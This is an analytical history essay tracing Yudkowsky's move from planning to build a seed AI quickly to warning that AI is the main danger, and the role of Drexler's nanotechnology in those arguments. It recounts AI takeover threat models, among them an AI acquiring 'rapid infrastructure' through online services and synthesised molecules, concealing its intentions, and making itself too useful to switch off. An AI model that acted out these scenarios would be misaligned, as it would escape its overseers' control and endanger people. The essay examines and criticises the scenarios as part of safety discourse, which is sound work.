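In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky wrote that the new danger left his plans almost unchanged. He had already meant to build AI as fast as possible, and now he wanted to do so before anyone built nanotechnology, "with a different reason". By January 1999 he was telling Brown that humanity's main hope was "a quick kill via AI". He worked out how to get there that spring, and his announcement of *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) reached the list on New Year's Day. The argument has five premises:

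1. Failure means an event that destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System.
2. Nanotechnology is the technology most likely to cause such an event.
3. Nobody can count on delaying it until 2020.
4. A mind greater than human could prevent the catastrophe.
5. AI is the quickest way to create such a mind, and people can speed it up.

Yudkowsky concluded that someone had to build a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

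His case against nanotechnology was a forecast about politics. He expected powerful organisations to develop the weapons at full speed while trying to keep them from everyone else, and then to use them for blackmail or attack. He expected other people to try to steal the technology or seize power. He admitted that he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos" and could find no account of what nanotechnology could do at each stage. One of the papers that persuaded him, and contributed to his pessimism about Foresight's shields, was *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud had presented at a Foresight conference in 1997.

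Yudkowsky set the deadline by estimating when each technology would arrive if work continued at its present pace and none of the others came first. For nanotechnology he started from Drexler's prediction of 2015, which *Wired* had quoted in 1995. He gave it a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012, then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier after news of breakthroughs and investment. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. He thought money and programmers could close AI's gap of about ten years, but that uploading would come far too late. These dates were his own best guesses, and his estimate for nanotechnology was badly wrong.

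The project would begin with volunteers writing an open-source AI that helped programmers find bugs. Companies would adopt it to save money, and an industry would grow up around it. Later versions would improve their own code, and a final seed AI would run on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky's best existing example of a seed AI was Lenat's EURISKO, which Drexler had also cited in *Engines of Creation*. If governments banned the work, the project should be ready to move abroad or go underground. Yudkowsky was relying here on Drexler's argument against bans, that the research would continue somewhere else.

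### If nanotechnology came first

Yudkowsky thought the race might already be lost, and he devoted one of the plan's longest sections to that possibility. In that case, his first priority was to keep some people alive, probably on a space station that could support itself and its descendants indefinitely. He proposed designing these stations before the technology to build them existed, which Drexler called "design-ahead."

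Yudkowsky thought it would be more effective to design a "brute-force" seed AI in advance and wait for nanotechnology to supply computers fast enough to run it. He drew an analogy to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. He believed that Deep Blue examined two billion moves a second against Kasparov's two, so that speed had made up for a billionfold lack of understanding. Deep Blue's actual speed was closer to 200 million positions a second. Chess also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is weak evidence that speed could make up for a lack of understanding in designing minds. If the AI failed, Yudkowsky thought people might attach tiny devices to their neurons and try to become clever enough to finish it. He recognized, however, that weapons would probably arrive before any machine that could work safely inside a brain.

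All of this required early access to the technology, so he wanted Zyvex and similar companies to know who he was. He thought that "getting an endorsement from Eric Drexler might also prove effective." He also suggested storing what people knew about AI somewhere likely to survive, such as Australia, in case the prospect of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war.

### What the plan took for granted about AI

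The plan works only if a superhuman AI would choose to protect people. When Yudkowsky described the Singularity as a goal, he defined it as the existence of at least one greater-than-human mind "with enough power to prevent catastrophe". He did not expect anyone to control that mind. In June 1999 he had written that a superhuman AI built by one side in a war would soon become a side of its own. He also doubted that it mattered whether a grown-up mind had started as "a baby human or a baby AI".

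Yudkowsky had thought about the possibility that AI would kill everyone. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* he was still sure that the "Powers", his word for superhuman minds, would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for their atoms. He was willing to accept that outcome. He argued that humanity would die out some day anyway, and might do so while giving birth to something greater. He added that his commitment to the Singularity hardly depended on whether the probability of such outcomes was 0 or 90 per cent.

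This helps explain how Yudkowsky defined failure. A nanotechnological war might leave no intelligence at all, while an AI that killed every human would itself be intelligent, so only the war clearly counted as failure. He wrote that most people in the movement wanted to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible, but also that nobody was in a position to be picky about what kind of Singularity they got.

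The calculation is different for anyone whose first concern is that people survive. Suppose nanotechnology would kill everyone with probability p if it came first, and a seed AI would do so with probability q. Racing to build the AI helps only if q is smaller than p, even assuming that the project could win the race and that a benevolent AI would then remove the danger from nanotechnology. Hurrying might also make q larger. Yudkowsky argued at length that p was high but offered no comparable argument that q was low. When Brown asked him in January 1999 to make sure the AI would be sane even if its designer "got hit by a truck", Yudkowsky answered that sanity was mostly a matter of not doing stupid things. He said he had already written down most of the major precautions in his paper on AI design.

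### The Singularity Institute and the September talk

That paper was *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Yudkowsky had posted a half-finished version in September 1998 and later finished part of a new one. He announced this version, 2.0a, shortly after midnight on 18 May 2000, the day before Foresight's gathering opened. "The theory of general intelligence has arrived," he wrote, adding that he would take the paper to Foresight if he could print it.

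In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. He had estimated in the plan that such an institute would need about $100,000 to start, and had said he was extremely reluctant to found it. He soon attached a note to the plan calling much of it obsolete. He now thought a small private team might build a seed AI without first creating an industry.

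Foresight's next gathering, in Palo Alto from 8 to 10 September, gave the new Singularity Institute an audience. The Foresight Institute's *2000 Fall Foresight Gathering* (2000) listed Drexler, Vinge, the founder of Zyvex and Peter Thiel among the speakers. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, later became a major donor to the Singularity Institute. The organisers billed Yudkowsky as having a plan to make AI happen sooner, "because in his view we need it right now."

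Yudkowsky did give the talk, but it covered more than the programme had promised. That October, Atkins called it "Eliezer's talk on friendly AI", using Yudkowsky's name for AI that its designers have made benevolent. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, said only that it had "touched on" the subject. Minsky spoke next and described an AI that, when asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware to do it.

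By his own account, Yudkowsky went to the microphone and began to explain that such a machine would be letting a minor goal override the larger one it was meant to serve. Minsky interrupted to say that nobody could really define friendliness, then asked for someone to take Yudkowsky away from the microphone. Christine Peterson led him off. Yudkowsky wrote this account, which gives only his side, five months later to answer rumours of a shouting match. In an earlier message, from October, he had remembered the example differently, with another mathematical problem and an AI that killed people to stop them from interfering. He also complained there that Minsky had not got very far with the question, but he credited Minsky with the Riemann example in the paper he was writing on friendly AI.

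## What remained of Drexler's ideas once AI itself became the danger

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky asked whether a mind beyond the human level would be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", and described a design meant to make it benevolent. He had mostly taken the answer for granted in his plan of the year before. He still wanted to build such a mind quickly, and did not give that up until about the end of 2002.

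### From rescue to threat

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated his change of mind to late 2002. He had come to understand optimisation, the search for whatever best satisfies a goal, in a new way, and so he re-examined the AI designs he had proposed in 1997. He concluded that, to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed everyone.

Yudkowsky recalled giving up his earlier confidence in stages. When he first accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he "still believed the Singularity was invulnerable". He thought that if people survived long enough, it would happen, and the resulting mind would be too intelligent to go wrong. Later he accepted that someone had to design for friendliness, but he did not really believe the attempt could fail. He compared himself to a teenager who knows about car accidents but doesn't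 wear a seat belt.

This account fits the plan of 2000, which had a long section on what to do if nanotechnology came first and nothing comparable on what to do if the AI turned out badly. But it is a memory from six years later, told as a lesson in how to reason, and it leaves out that Yudkowsky's standard of success had changed as well as his estimate of the danger. In 1998 he had considered that superhuman minds might take people apart for their atoms, and had been willing to accept it. By 2008 he was writing about "six billion bodies falling" as the plainest kind of failure.

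As a result, Yudkowsky stopped trying to build an AI. He decided to say that he did not know how to do it safely and was not ready to write code, which he thought lowered his standing among other AI researchers. He also gave up an argument he had used himself, that a project that delays to work on safety will lose to one that doesn't. He now thought that even the best of the competing projects could kill everyone.

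Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, repeated that argument to him in a comment on the essay. Legg expected that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first would probably not be first to build one. Another reader answered that there was no point in finishing sooner unless the plan led to a good outcome. Both could be right, in which case careful researchers would lose the race and the winner would build something dangerous.

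Yudkowsky also considered enhancing human intelligence as an alternative. In a message of December 2002, he said he would like to see organisations work on it, but that too few people cared enough to pay for it, while computers kept getting faster. The Singularity Institute had been founded to bring about AI, but its purpose changed. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines repeatedly make themselves more intelligent.

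### Nanotechnology as a way for an AI to act

Nanotechnology, which had been the disaster that AI would prevent, stayed in the argument as the means by which an AI could cause a disaster.

The new version is in Yudkowsky's *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press book that Bostrom co-edited. When Yudkowsky circulated a draft, he called it the new standard introduction to friendly AI and asked people to link to it instead of the 2001 paper.

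In the chapter, Yudkowsky answered the common objection that a computer program has no hands. He argued that a very intelligent program would look for what he called "rapid infrastructure", a way to change the physical world quickly and on a large scale. It might begin with only an internet connection and the services that anyone can order online. He compared the task to breaking into a computer, where an intruder combines several small weaknesses to gain full control and tries another path if one is blocked.

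Human industry would be very slow compared with a superintelligence's thinking. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a machine superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times faster than a person. At that rate, waiting three days for a courier would be like waiting more than eighty years. Drexler's machines would shorten the wait, since they would work at molecular speeds and a single one could copy itself until there were enough to form an industry.

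Yudkowsky (2022) used the same example in *AGI ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster. In the example, an AI has commercial laboratories make molecules it designed, the molecules form a crude factory, and the factory leads to machines that spread around the world and kill everyone at once. He presented this as a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence would do at least as well, perhaps by a method nobody has thought of.

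*AGI Ruin* also uses nanotechnology to mark how capable an AI has to be before a mistake is fatal. One of Yudkowsky's thresholds is enough intelligence to build nanotechnology and get onto the internet without permission. He argues that beyond that point people have to succeed on the first serious attempt. They could not safely train such an AI by letting it fail at nanotechnology a million times, so its good behaviour would have to carry over from much easier tasks.

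Yudkowsky's idea of a "pivotal act" closely resembles Drexler's hope that a "leading force" would use its temporary advantage to make sure it had no equals. Yudkowsky thinks the first people with a powerful, controllable AI would have to use it to do something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an uncontrolled one. His usual example is a swarm of nanomachines that destroys the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He says he does not recommend this and uses it to show how much power the task would take. He does not credit Drexler with the idea, and he had dismissed active shields in 1999, so the resemblance may not reflect Drexler's influence.

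### Whether the conclusion depends on it

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares call Drexler's *Nanosystems* the classic book on what small-scale engineering could achieve. They think a superintelligence could probably build machines of that kind, but they describe this as a guess that "isn't critical" to their case. In the takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It*, they deliberately avoid giving the AI any general ability to build things atom by atom. Molecular machines do appear in the story's last chapter, where the AI pushes technology towards its physical limits. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another page on the book's site, lists them among the chapter's speculative technologies, along with artificial versions of the ribosome.

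However, the argument does need something to take nanotechnology's place. In a discussion under *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, a reader suggested that Yudkowsky talk instead about engineered pandemics, which people find easier to believe. Someone who appears to be Yudkowsky rejected this, arguing that until an AI had its own means of manufacture, it would have no reason to kill the people who keep its computers running. Others suggested that the AI could use ordinary robots or get people to build what it needed.

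These alternatives would be slower and easier to notice. Without nanotechnology, an AI might depend on people for years, giving them more chances to see that something was wrong. This would not ensure their safety, since a superintelligence might hide its intentions or make itself too useful to switch off. But nanotechnology adds considerable support to the claim that the end would be sudden and leave no chance for a second attempt.

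Some sympathetic readers thought the nanotechnology example did more harm than good. *For FAI*, an essay from around 2013 by someone who worked on materials, accepted that a superintelligent AI could take over by manipulating people and out-planning its opponents. It argued that adding nanotechnology could only make the story less likely, since two events together are never more probable than one of them alone, and would put off the physicists the movement wanted to attract. Other readers answered that nanotechnology was one of many possible routes, and that the chance of at least one working was higher than the chance for any single route. That answer is right if the story is only an illustration, though the objection holds if it is a prediction. Yudkowsky has called it an illustration, but he has returned to it for many years.

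### The argument from biology

The dispute over whether anyone could build such machines is older than Yudkowsky's use of them. In 2001 the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley called self-replicating mechanical nanobots "simply not possible in our world". Freitas and Merkle quote and dispute this remark in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Living cells are the main evidence that such machines are possible. *The future of nanotechnology*, a *Physics World* article, calls the argument from living cells Drexler's most compelling, and Yudkowsky relies on it too.

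He and Soares point out that algae are already microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves in less than a day. They then explain why engineers might do better. Evolution changes one thing at a time, and each change has to be useful by itself. Suppose a better design needs five genes and each is present in a tenth of the population. The chance that one organism has all five is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

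or one in 100,000, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the combination. Even a single gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations on average to spread through a population of 100,000. An engineer can make all five changes at once.

Proteins are also weak, because the forces that keep them folded are much weaker than the bonds in diamond. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an artificial red blood cell that Freitas designed on paper in 1998, partly drawing on earlier work of this kind. The cell, a tiny pressure vessel of diamond or corundum, would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as natural cells of the same volume. They accept that this design might well fail, but argue that engineers need only one design that works.

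Drexler had made much the same case in 1986, down to the remark that evolution proceeds by small changes. But Yudkowsky and Soares also point out a false assumption in *Nanosystems* that had affected a later estimate of how fast replicators could spread. They note that scientists argued over the book, and they credit it with helping to start the 1990s boom in nanomaterials.

A biologist who replied to *For FAI* agreed that cells show remarkable molecular machines are possible, but said they also show that such machines work in water, make frequent errors and use a lot of energy just to repair themselves. Another reader objected that nobody would have predicted a jet aircraft from studying birds. Cells are therefore strong evidence for self-copying molecular machines in general, but weaker evidence for stiff, precise machines made of something like diamond.

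### Ten months with a diamond surface

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky called his imagined machines "diamondoid bacteria". In 2023 a computational physicist who simulates materials at this scale traced the phrase to a tweet Yudkowsky posted in September 2021. To most chemists, "diamondoid" means a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons. Drexler's followers use it more loosely, for any very stiff material like diamond.

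The idea had real research behind it. In the early 2000s, Freitas and Merkle started a collaboration to build a "nanofactory" by placing carbon atoms on a diamond surface with a fine tip. They hoped to assemble complex structures on a large scale by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Almost all of the work was theoretical. One of their simulations tested a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on the surface, but the atoms tended to come away again with the tool. A tip made with germanium failed four times out of five, and one made with silicon failed every time. In a later and more detailed simulation, the germanium tip succeeded every time, which the physicist found hard to believe.

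Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental group in the collaboration. He had publicly criticised Drexler's proposals in 2004 but thought the research worth doing. His group began work in 2008, spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of its surface. Researchers working with silicon can often repair a damaged microscope tip by pressing it gently into the sample, but with diamond they have to take the tip to a piece of metal, restore it there and bring it back. The group changed to silicon and operated a tiny mechanical switch, but it never placed carbon on diamond.

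Moriarty told the physicist that science was "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario, and that nobody had yet used such tips to build even a simple three-dimensional structure. The physicist guessed that Drexler's nanofactories were at least sixty years off at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

This is good evidence against Drexler's early forecasts, and against Yudkowsky's guess in 1999 that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which would not work at the current rate. One defender of the scenario made this point. He gave about a 50 per cent chance that a million superintelligences would produce some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only a 5 per cent chance that it would be made of diamondoid, and admitted that these were wild guesses.

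Yudkowsky broadly endorsed that reply and said he now mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria. The physicist answered that this was worse, since ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, the strong links in which atoms share electrons. In the discussion under *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, Yudkowsky explained that he meant the weakest links, since steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. He conceded that bone is a harder case, because its individual bonds are about as strong as diamond's and it is weaker mainly due to its irregular structure. Another physicist pointed out that diamond shatters easily, and estimated that the best carbon composite would beat the toughest biological materials by less than a factor of ten. That would still be a large advantage, but much smaller than a comparison of the bonds suggests.

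### The missing laboratory work

In the 2022 discussion where Yudkowsky recalled his childhood reading, a participant raised a different objection, accusing him of skipping the many small steps and the large amount of physical labour between knowing that a machine is possible and having one. Published papers come from different laboratories with different equipment, so they are consistent with many versions of how matter behaves at this scale. A superintelligence could list all of those versions but would have to do experiments to find out which is true.

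Yudkowsky answered in that discussion that biology, physics and design work done in advance give high confidence that such machines can exist. This is Drexler's exploratory engineering again, which shows that a technology is possible but not how long it would take to develop. On timing, Yudkowsky and Soares say only that the problem seems to be mostly one of thinking, and that they don't expect the testing to take very long.

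Yudkowsky can point to one success, in protein folding. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out the shapes proteins fold into, and he notes that they ask this less often since AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, learned to predict many of them. That is a fair warning against calling a problem too hard for AI. But AlphaFold 2 learned from a very large collection of protein structures measured in laboratories, and no comparable collection exists for machines that nobody has built.

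### Where Drexler parted from him

Yudkowsky was confident in 2022 that Drexler agreed with him about the physics, but they disagree about AI. In his 2018 talk and a 2019 Future of Humanity Institute report, both titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued that people should expect advanced AI to take the form of many services rather than one agent with goals of its own.

Drexler starts from how engineers develop AI: they try out designs, train systems on particular tasks, test them and keep what works. As AI takes over more of this work, progress speeds up, which produces better AI to do the work. Yudkowsky's seed AI speeds up its own progress by rewriting itself, but Drexler's account doesn't require any single program to do that. The result is a growing collection of AI services, each of which does a bounded job, such as translating a text or designing a part, and then stops.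 Some of them develop new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, without any of them pursuing goals for the world at large.

Drexler's view here is recognisably similar to that of *Engines of Creation*, which described AI mainly as automated engineering. He accepts that people could still build agents with long-term goals, and that they could misuse services. But he thinks the world would already have very capable AI to help check and resist them.

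In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky answers proposals of this kind. He argues that any system strong enough to stop someone else from building a dangerous AI is itself dangerous, whatever job it has. He also thinks that abilities spread beyond the task people wanted them for, so a system that can drive red cars, for example, can also drive blue ones. One of his standard examples of a job that needs such general and dangerous intelligence is designing nanotechnology, which Drexler had often used as an example of a job for design software. Much of their disagreement is about whether a machine can be that good at engineering without also being good at pursuing goals in the world.

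### Foresight's decentralised alternative

Drexler's old colleagues at Foresight took his side. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper for a colloquium at the University of California, Los Angeles, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017) looked for ways to reduce both dangers without putting any human or machine in charge of the world.

For nanotechnology, they returned to the active shield. They thought the most advanced stage was still decades away and, like Drexler in 1986, feared deliberate abuse more than accidents. Inspectors would have to detect molecular-scale work in small laboratories, which seems to require constant surveillance. They proposed an automatic network of monitors that would watch one another and reveal information to people only when something crossed a line agreed in advance. Engineers would design the system in the open, and all sides would switch it on at the same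 time.

Peterson and colleagues also saw a flaw in design-ahead. If every side has finished designs and is waiting for the tools, whoever gets the tools first has a reason to attack, if only from fear that the others will. They saw "no simple answer to this challenge". Yudkowsky had warned the Extropians in 1999 that nanotechnology would favour a first strike.

On AI, they criticised Bostrom and Yudkowsky for trying to design a perfect dictator. They argued that civilisation is already a superintelligence made of people, companies and machines. It has no single goal, and it serves human interests fairly well because most dealings within it are voluntary. New AI systems should therefore join it in large numbers, working for many owners, so that none can dominate. In support, they cited Drexler's 1986 remark that AI systems might control AI systems, an idea he had not developed at the time.

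They agreed with Bostrom that a sudden takeover by the first powerful AI was both more likely and more dangerous than a gradual change. They argued that anyone able to give such an AI the right goal should also be able to stop it from taking over, and should do that instead. This argument works against someone who thinks people can give an AI the right goal, but it does not help if Yudkowsky is right that nobody knows how to do either. The plan also depends on computers that are very hard to break into, and they admitted that most of the necessary methods had been known since the 1960s and 1970s but the industry had not adopted them.

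Voluntary exchange protects people only while they have something to offer. Peterson and colleagues recognised that human work might become almost worthless, a concern close to Drexler's old fear of states that no longer need their people. They suggested gradually giving everyone tradeable rights to the unclaimed resources of space, so that people would own capital if the economy no longer needed their labour.
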